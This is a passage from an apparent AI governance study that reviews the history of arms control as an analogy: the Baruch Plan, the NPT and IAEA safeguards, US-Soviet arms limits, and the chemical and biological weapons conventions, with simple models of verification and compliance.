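A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so if states kept such plants, inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended. In March 1946, a report by a group of American officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal therefore proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants itself. Any enrichment plant in national hands would then break the rules, whatever its purpose, and its discovery would warn other states well before the owner had a bomb.

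Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties for violators and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to block them. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the UN and regarded the veto as its only protection there. Acheson thought the addition provocative and pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

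The two sides also disagreed about who should give up what first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working, so the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning the weapons first, destroying all stocks within three months, and discussing control afterwards. The Americans would then have had to disarm without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. It was already doing so, under a crash programme that Stalin had ordered in August 1945.

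At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

Historians disagree about whether better terms could have saved the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several accounts of its failure. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, while Zaidi and Dafoe also blame excessive secrecy, fears for sovereignty and American domestic politics. Writing in Asterisk, Carl Robichaud cites Gromyko, who recalled forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Stalin ordered the bomb built before the plan was proposed, which supports Gromyko's recollection even though it came so late. Better terms would probably not have prevented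 the Soviet refusal, though they might have made it more embarrassing.

### The bargain of 1968

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in August 1949, a few months after an American intelligence report had given mid-1953 as the most likely date. Britain, France and China had tested their own by 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union now had a common interest in limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, and they negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together. In Boudreaux and colleagues' account, which Hatz also reviews, this cooperation became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

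The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its parties into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep their weapons, but they must not help others acquire them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, including enrichment. A party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

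The early NPT was weak, and Robichaud compares it to a white picket fence. France and China did not join until 1992, and several states with weapons programmes also stayed outside. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. It now has 191 parties, but India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

### What inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, carries out inspections to check whether nuclear material has gone missing. It measures losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that a state could put into a bomb quickly, such as separated plutonium, the agency aims to detect a loss within a month.

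Each state reports what it holds, and inspectors treat each plant rather like a bank account:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

The result is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has an error. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%. The error is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a thief could take enough for one bomb without the accounts showing it. Accounting works much better for sealed containers and fuel rods, which inspectors can count. If a state has tampered with 10 of 100 containers, inspectors who open 20 at random will find at least one of the 10 about 90% of the time.

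Seals and cameras record some of what happens between inspectors' visits. The agency has to measure the whole stock again only if that record is interrupted.

None of these measures can detect a plant that the state has not declared. So in 1997 the agency began offering states an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to more places at short notice, and the right to take environmental samples that can reveal traces of secret enrichment. The protocol is voluntary, and Robichaud counts 140 states that have it in force.

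### Suppliers and protectors

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting states responded with a "trigger list" of equipment they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Export controls make a bomb programme slower and more expensive and give other governments more chances to notice it, but they cannot stop a determined buyer forever. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, for example, ran a smuggling network that sold enrichment technology to several states.

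Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend its allies in Europe and Asia and expected them to stay non-nuclear in return, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its Warsaw Pact allies. When South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1975, American officials warned that the purchase put the whole alliance at risk, and South Korea cancelled it. The officials could cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a standard, but their leverage came from the alliance.

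### Whether the treaty made the difference

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. How much of this gap is due to the regime depends heavily on how good the forecast was, although the gap is often presented as the regime's achievement.

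Kennedy relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which listed eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973. Four of them, China, India, Israel and South Africa, eventually did, although South Africa dismantled its six weapons in 1989. McNamara expected many others to follow as costs fell, but that wider spread did not happen. Analysts at the time mostly assumed that a state able to build a bomb would do so.

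The regime's effectiveness score depends heavily on how many states would have acquired nuclear weapons without it. Nine states have them now, and the score treats the five that had tested by 1968 as the best achievable outcome. If there would have been 25 nuclear states without the regime, the score is (9 − 25) / (5 − 25) = 0.8. If there would have been only ten, it is (9 − 10) / (5 − 10) = 0.2. Nobody can say which figure is nearer the truth, so the forecast cannot establish how effective the regime was.

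Comparing treaty members with non-members has the selection problem that Downs and colleagues raised, because states that never wanted nuclear weapons had good reason to sign. The political scientist Richard Betts posed this objection as a challenge to name one country that would have sought nuclear weapons if not for the treaty.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for selection statistically. They estimated each state's willingness to bind itself from its record of joining other treaties, then compared NPT members with similarly willing non-members. States that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty itself matters, but the method cannot detect whether a government had privately decided to give up the bomb shortly before it signed. Also, only about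 a dozen and a half states have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so reclassifying a few cases could change the result considerably.

The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of the alliances and export controls that developed around it. There is stronger evidence that all three together restrained some states, such as South Korea, than that the treaty alone did.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

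Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s it built a secret enrichment programme, partly at a research centre where IAEA inspectors checked declared material twice a year. The inspectors found nothing wrong with that material and had no routine right to look in the other buildings. The programme was discovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and special UN teams dismantled it.

In North Korea the inspectors did detect cheating. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's samples showed that it had done so several times. North Korea refused inspectors access to two waste sites, bargained with the United States for a decade, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments knew about the violation for more than ten years before the test, but none was willing to risk a war to stop North Korea.

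Iran's case is still open. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the next day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. The United States joined on 22 June. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran then held an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which would contain about ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a wider war.

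Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) return to the bombed sites. Its stock of highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for in November, and the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the first attacks, and no inspector has seen it. The agency has grown more concerned about this plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). It can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted material, although the missing record does not prove that it has.

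In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes, with Russia, China and Niger against. Then 130 Iranian lawmakers called for withdrawal from the NPT. According to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, they argued that accepting inspections had brought Iran no security and had helped its enemies choose targets. The argument is self-serving, given Iran's record of concealment, but other governments may find it persuasive. A state has less reason to make declarations if it expects attackers to use them.

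These disputes dominated the NPT's five-yearly review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Meanwhile, the five recognised nuclear states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) reports that the deleted passages included a call for a successor to the last US-Russian arms treaty. The NPT's obligations remain in force, and its next review will be in 2031.

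### Limits between the superpowers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. One froze the number of missile launchers, and the other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted each side to two missile-defence sites, later one, with 100 interceptors at each. The rationale for limiting defences was that a state able to shoot down most retaliatory missiles might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to ensure enough got through.

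Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union allowed inspectors on its territory, so the negotiators limited things that satellites could see, such as missile silos, submarines and large radars. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide forces from them. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then took the radar down.

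Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. The 1979 SALT II agreement therefore used counting rules. If a side had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. The US Senate never ratified the agreement, but both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 introduced on-site inspection, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspectors could visit a base at short notice, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Outside estimates put deployed warheads at about 1,700 on each side, which is above the limit largely because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

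It is unclear how much the ABM Treaty changed. The US Senate had come within one vote of blocking missile defence in 1969, and the technology worked badly. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and fifteen years later it had only 44 long-range interceptors. That was fewer than the treaty would have allowed, though they were not in the permitted place. The INF Treaty is a clearer success, because both sides destroyed modern missiles they had recently deployed.

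The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 because Russia had tested and deployed a missile the treaty banned, and American officials also complained that China was free to build such weapons. The United States had earlier justified leaving the ABM Treaty by citing the danger from states such as North Korea. In both cases, a country outside the treaty had made a two-party limit less attractive to the United States.

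### After New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. It stopped exchanging data, but both sides said they still respected the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a binding limit for the first time in more than half a century.

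President Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said extending the limits would not have helped the United States even if it had been legally possible, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). He pointed to China's build-up and to Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which New START had never covered.

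China has more than 600 warheads and argues that the United States and Russia, which have over 5,000 each, should make large cuts first. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Satellites still monitor the silos, but neither the United States nor Russia is obliged to let the other count the warheads on its missiles.

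### How American ideas reached Moscow

American strategists were the first to argue that defences could make war more likely, and Soviet leaders initially rejected the idea. When McNamara explained it to Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. The Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty five years later.

Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces the idea to a network of strategists and scientists at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. They developed it in the late 1950s, and several took it into government under Kennedy. It reached Soviet scientists through the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both blocs met privately, and later Soviet officials through the negotiations. This epistemic community was American, unlike the transnational one Haas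 describes for ozone, and it had to persuade its own government before it could influence another.

Adler allows that Moscow had its own reasons. The United States had started to build a missile defence in 1969, and Soviet leaders had good reason to fear a race against American electronics. The American programme might have led to the same treaty even if Soviet leaders had not changed their minds. The ideas explain the form of the agreement better than its timing. A government that only feared losing a race could have asked for a freeze on both sides' missiles and defences, but the ABM Treaty specifically protects each side's ability to retaliate.

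### Small groups and dominant powers

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups cooperate more easily, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and the others notice if it fails to contribute. Duncan Snidal extended the argument to states in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), showing that a few large states can sustain cooperation without any single leader.

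The nuclear cases support this only in part. The Baruch Plan and SALT both depended on the same two states, yet one failed and the other held for years. A simple model of a repeated game suggests why. Let R be what a side earns each year while both comply, P what it earns once both have given up the treaty, and T what it earns while it cheats undetected. If a payoff next year is worth a fraction d of the same payoff today, and others need m years to discover cheating, compliance pays when

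dᵐ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5, and the treaty survives if cheating goes undetected for six years. If T is 20, the right-hand side rises to about 0.89, and a two-year delay destroys the treaty. In 1946 a secret bomb programme would have given a country an enormous advantage and could stay hidden for years. By 1972 each side had thousands of warheads, so a few extra silos gained it little, and satellites would soon have found them. The number of actors was the same, but the gain from cheating and the time needed to detect it had both fallen.

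The number of major arsenals also matters. Two states could bargain over just their own arsenals as long as no third one counted for much, but the growth of China's arsenal ended that.

A rival theory holds that cooperation requires a dominant power. Charles Kindleberger, in *The World in Depression* (1973), blamed the length of the 1930s slump on the lack of a country both able and willing to stabilise the world economy. Robert Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that rules can outlast the power that created them, because they are easier to keep than to replace and because they help governments learn about each other. Both were writing about economics, so testing their arguments on the nuclear cases means extending them to a new field.

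In 1946 the United States was the only nuclear power and had by far the largest economy, but it could not impose the Baruch Plan. Kindleberger could answer that it was unwilling to make the main sacrifice, giving up its bombs first. The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal when they agreed to the SALT limits, so those limits did not need a dominant power.

Non-proliferation fits Kindleberger's argument better. Francis Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a central aim of American policy throughout the nuclear age. The United States used treaties, defence guarantees, sanctions and threats against allies as well as enemies. Even so, it needed the Soviet Union to restrain the Warsaw Pact and to help write the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The evidence for Keohane's argument is mixed. The NPT outlived the Cold War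 and gained members, but Russia gave up New START's inspections and data exchanges, which were cheap and informative, over the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with arms control.

### The eight conditions in 1946, 1968 and 1972

| Condition | Baruch Plan, 1946 | NPT, 1968 | US-Soviet limits, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few key actors | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Verifiability | Not met | Not met | Met |
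| Available substitutes | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Separability | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| Low military value | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Industry support | No code | Partly met | No code |
| Great-power backing | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| Expert agreement | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |

The Additional Protocol raises the NPT's rating for verifiability to "partly met" after 1997. Alliances count as a partial substitute for nuclear weapons because neutral states had no allies. Industry support is rated "partly met" because West German and Japanese firms feared that inspectors would leak their secrets, and accepted the treaty only after negotiators restricted routine inspections to agreed points within each plant.

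Nuclear weapons had high military value in all three cases, but only the Baruch Plan asked great powers to give them up. The NPT and SALT got around this obstacle by demanding less. The NPT let the great powers keep their arsenals, and SALT left each side able to destroy the other.

The Baruch Plan's grade is none. The NPT, with its supplier controls and guarantees, gets a moderate grade as of late 2026. The evidence that it restrained states is fairly good, but North Korea has the bomb and nobody outside Iran can say where Iran's uranium is. The US-Soviet limits also get a moderate grade from 1987, when the two sides began destroying missiles, until Russia's suspension in 2023. Their grade has been none since February 2026.

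## Chemical and biological weapons

In 1925 governments banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in a single treaty. Nearly every state has since joined two more treaties that ban possession, one for each kind of weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections of arsenals and private factories, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Such close comparisons are rare in arms control, and this one helps to show how much difference inspection makes and why states accept it for one weapon and refuse it for another.

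### The Hague declaration and the Geneva Protocol

In 1899 the Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* committed its signatories not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas. The commitment applied only in wars between signatories, and it lapsed if a state outside the declaration joined the war.

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened almost 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. The following month, a member of the House of Commons asked whether any agreement covered gas released without projectiles. The minister conceded that the 1899 Hague declaration mentioned only projectiles, but said its purpose was obviously to stop the gas (Hansard, 1915). Britain released its own chlorine that September. Better wording would probably have made little difference,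 because both sides were soon firing gas shells as well. By 1918, gas had killed around 90,000 people and injured about a million.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and "bacteriological" weapons in war. States could still make and store both, and many reserved the right to retaliate. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) calls the protocol closer to a pledge not to strike first than to a limit on weapons. It needed no inspectors because victims would notice a gas attack. American chemical firms and the US Army's gas service lobbied against the protocol, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

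### Why the main powers did not use gas in the Second World War

Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used gas and plague in China. The main powers all had large stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Germany also had nerve agents, which its enemies lacked.

One explanation is fear of retaliation. Italy and Japan used gas against Ethiopia and China, which could not reply in kind, but Britain and Germany, which could, did not use it against each other. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that this fear, not international disapproval, restrains armies during war. German experts wrongly told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. But fear of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing cities. It also does little to explain why the United States did not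 use gas on Japanese-held islands in 1945, when Japan had few means of replying.

Gas was also an awkward weapon. It depended on the wind, troops with masks could fight through it, and contaminated ground slowed an advancing army. Professional soldiers still saw uses for it. British commanders planned in 1940 to spray mustard gas on any German landing, and some American officers wanted to use gas on the Pacific islands.

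Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares the use of gas in World War II with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Governments began the war hoping to restrain all three, but only the restraint on gas lasted. Legro attributes the difference to military culture, or each service's beliefs about how to fight. Most armies regarded gas as a nuisance that did not fit those beliefs, so they trained little with it and were badly prepared to use it when an occasion arose. His comparison is valuable, but an army may dislike a weapon because it works poorly, so the influence of culture is hard to separate from that of low battlefield value.

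Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), gives more weight to the prohibition itself. The Hague delegates had banned gas shells before anyone had used them in a major war, so gas was already forbidden when it appeared. Flamethrowers, which are just as cruel, never got that status. Price argues that the threat of retaliation could deter only because everyone already treated gas as a separate category, which made any use a clear escalation.

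Fear of retaliation fits the decisions of individual leaders better than Price's argument does. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas and told them to ignore the moral objections. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. Price's argument is more useful for explaining why leaders treated gas differently from high explosive in the first place. The Geneva Protocol helped to establish that distinction, but there is little evidence that it would have restrained leaders facing an enemy who could not retaliate.

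Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s supports this reading. Iraq had joined the Protocol but used mustard gas and nerve agents for years against an opponent with little ability to respond. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, cites Iranian figures of some 50,000 casualties, including about 5,000 deaths.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

Negotiations on a complete ban on chemical weapons began in Geneva in 1980, and in 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft in person (Carnahan, *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*). Western governments insisted on compulsory inspections, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. That October, the Government of Canada's *Systems Study of an International Verification Organization on Chemical Weapons* (1987) said inspectors would have to visit stockpiles, destruction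 plants, weapons factories and the civilian chemical industry. Civilian industry was the hardest to inspect because it had thousands of plants.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that suits that purpose. The ban therefore covers newly invented poisons. Inspectors concentrate on the chemicals in three lists, called schedules, and a fourth group covers ordinary chemical plants.

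| Group | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | A state may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Plants report even fairly small amounts and face inspection |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants report output above 30 tonnes a year and face inspection above 200 |
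| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and plastics ingredients | Plants report output above 200 tonnes a year and may face inspection |

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then checks the declaration and monitors the destruction. Members originally had ten years to finish. The Convention's *Order of destruction* let a state that was behind schedule apply for an extension until 2012 at the latest. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The other members tolerated both delays, and inspectors could see that the work was continuing.

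In routine industry visits, inspectors compare a plant's records and equipment with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. If a member suspects a secret site, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the suspected state cannot refuse it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The host may, however, cover equipment or lock away papers unrelated to chemical weapons, a procedure called managed access. As of 2025, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments have been reluctant to risk an inspection that finds nothing, and the possibility of one probably deters less each year that none is requested.

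### Why the chemical industry agreed

American firms worried about trade secrets, legal liability, export restrictions and the cost of compliance, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. In a 1993 paper, the Office of Technology Assessment called the conflict between gathering enough information and protecting trade secrets unavoidable, but concluded that firms could limit the damage by preparing.

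Chemical companies took part in trial inspections and helped negotiators write rules for protecting confidential data. Vaynman and Volpe point out that domestic regulators already inspected the industry, and that by the 1990s its technology was mature enough to hold few secrets useful to competitors. Firms also had a commercial reason to want their governments to join the convention. Like the Montreal Protocol, it restricts trade with non-members, and the main American chemical trade association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports.

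The US Congress still limited inspections. Its 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds, which the treaty does not allow, and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country.

### Destruction, Syria and Novichok

On 7 July 2023 the OPCW (2023) confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared, which totalled 72,304 tonnes. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

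A state that gives up its declared stockpile may still be able to carry out chemical attacks. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburban area of Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes and pressure from its ally Russia, Syria joined the convention and gave up the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. Investigators later blamed its forces for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. The convention's schedules omit chlorine because water treatment and industry need it everywhere, so the OPCW could not have removed Syria's supply. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, but Russia protected it from penalties in the UN Security Council.

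President Bashar al-Assad was overthrown in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. The OPCW said in 2025 that more than 100 sites might have links to the old chemical weapons programme, far more than Assad had declared. Over a decade of inspections, inspectors had come to doubt Syria's declaration but had not found everything it left out.

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, but in March 2018 the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling the discarded container. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with another Novichok. Russia denied responsibility for both attacks, but a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President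 Putin must have authorised the Salisbury operation. The convention's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, although its general ban already covered them. Factory inspections are unlikely to detect the few grams an assassin needs.

The war in Ukraine has tested the rules on less deadly chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The OPCW found tear gas in samples from the Ukrainian front in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine and several Western governments blamed Russian troops, and the United States also accused them of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Russia denied the accusations.

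### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed in 1968 that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, where agreement looked harder. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory, and the United States saw no great need to insist on them.

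The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. Since 1987 members have been expected to file annual reports on their laboratories, but many do not. The convention has a small support office in Geneva but no inspectorate.

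The Soviet Union was one of the three states that sponsored the treaty and kept its official documents. It began vastly expanding its biological weapons programme around the time it signed. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories created in 1973 that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Estimates of the whole programme's workforce run to about 60,000. The programme included work on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

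In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and no inspector had the right to check. President Yeltsin admitted the military's role in 1992. Two years later a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson published a map showing that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

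Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from defectors, especially Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's sites, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s and Russia's main military laboratories stayed closed to foreigners.

### The verification protocol and the current talks

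Members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their main biological defence laboratories and certain other facilities, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would fail to catch cheats and would expose defence work and commercial secrets. That December the United States tried to end the negotiations permanently, and in 2002 the members settled for annual meetings instead.

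The objection about defence work had a real basis. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant capable of making germs, to study the threat. Officials considered this legal defensive research, but a foreign inspector might have seen a violation. The secrecy would also have worried any government trying to judge American compliance.

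Serious talks resumed in 2022, when members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group on strengthening it, with verification on the agenda. Members hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but by then it had not agreed on a verification system. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI-based verification system. He did not explain how the system would get data from laboratories that governments keep closed.

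### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general explanation for the absence of inspections. They argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating, and that a rival could use this other information in an attack or an arms race. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain why states fail to reach agreements, because inspections could in principle resolve that fear.

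Suppose that a state is deciding whether to arm in secret. Leaving out the small discount for delay, it will keep to an agreement if

[p + q(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

Here p is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and q is the chance that others detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most that the agreement can offer the state, and G is what the state would gain from having the weapon, both measured relative to what it would get if the agreement collapsed. The cost of trying is k. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

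With p = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the condition becomes 2 + 8q ≥ 7, so inspectors must have at least a 62.5% chance of detecting an unfinished programme in each period. If the weapon is worth only 10, the right side falls to 1 and the agreement holds without any inspection. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement. Their second condition, the security requirement, is that inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. No agreement is possible if the access needed to meet the first requirement violates the second.

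Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of the conflict between transparency and security is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct UN inspectors. The agency that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted access to his palaces. Saddam had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier teams while it was supporting plots against him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the two sides could have avoided the war without this conflict. That is probably too strong, because Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to obstruct inspectors.

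The theory fits the two conventions fairly well. With managed access and limits on what they may record, inspectors can search a chemical plant for banned substances without learning much else. A biological defence laboratory is harder to inspect safely because its files show which germs the country can't yet protect itself against.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention fits the theory less well. American leaders thought the gain from the weapons, G, was small, so a treaty without inspections looked safe to them. Soviet leaders evidently valued the weapons much more. The model assumes that each side knows how much the other would gain, so it can't explain an agreement that one side signed because it had misjudged the other.

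### Telling weapons from ordinary products

Vaynman and Volpe ask two questions about a technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which is close to what the separability condition measures. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. This matters because inspectors of a widespread technology will come across more unrelated secrets. The combinations of answers give four predictions.

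| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to agreement, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | States avoid or restrict inspections and watch from outside, as with battleships |
| Hard to tell apart | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them, as with nuclear plants | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements, as with cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe applied the scheme to 24 military technologies, some of which they split into periods, and found strong support for it. But the chemical and biological cases show a weakness. Both technologies are hard to tell apart from their civilian versions, and in both, special military units handle the weapons while much of the civilian economy uses the underlying science. The two therefore get the same ratings for most of the period, yet Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in the dead zone and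 chemistry among the cases that states can inspect.

Their reason is that civilian concerns weighed more heavily in biology. Biotechnology firms opposed inspections because they had active research to protect, whereas chemical firms had fewer secrets to protect. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation depend on an industry's age and secrecy, which their two ratings don't measure.

Industry opposition also explains 2001 much better than 1972. Governments left inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention before genetic engineering began in 1973, so they had no modern biotechnology industry to protect. Industry's objections did not matter until the treaty had existed for a quarter of a century. Soviet secrecy and American indifference better explain the original decision to omit inspections.

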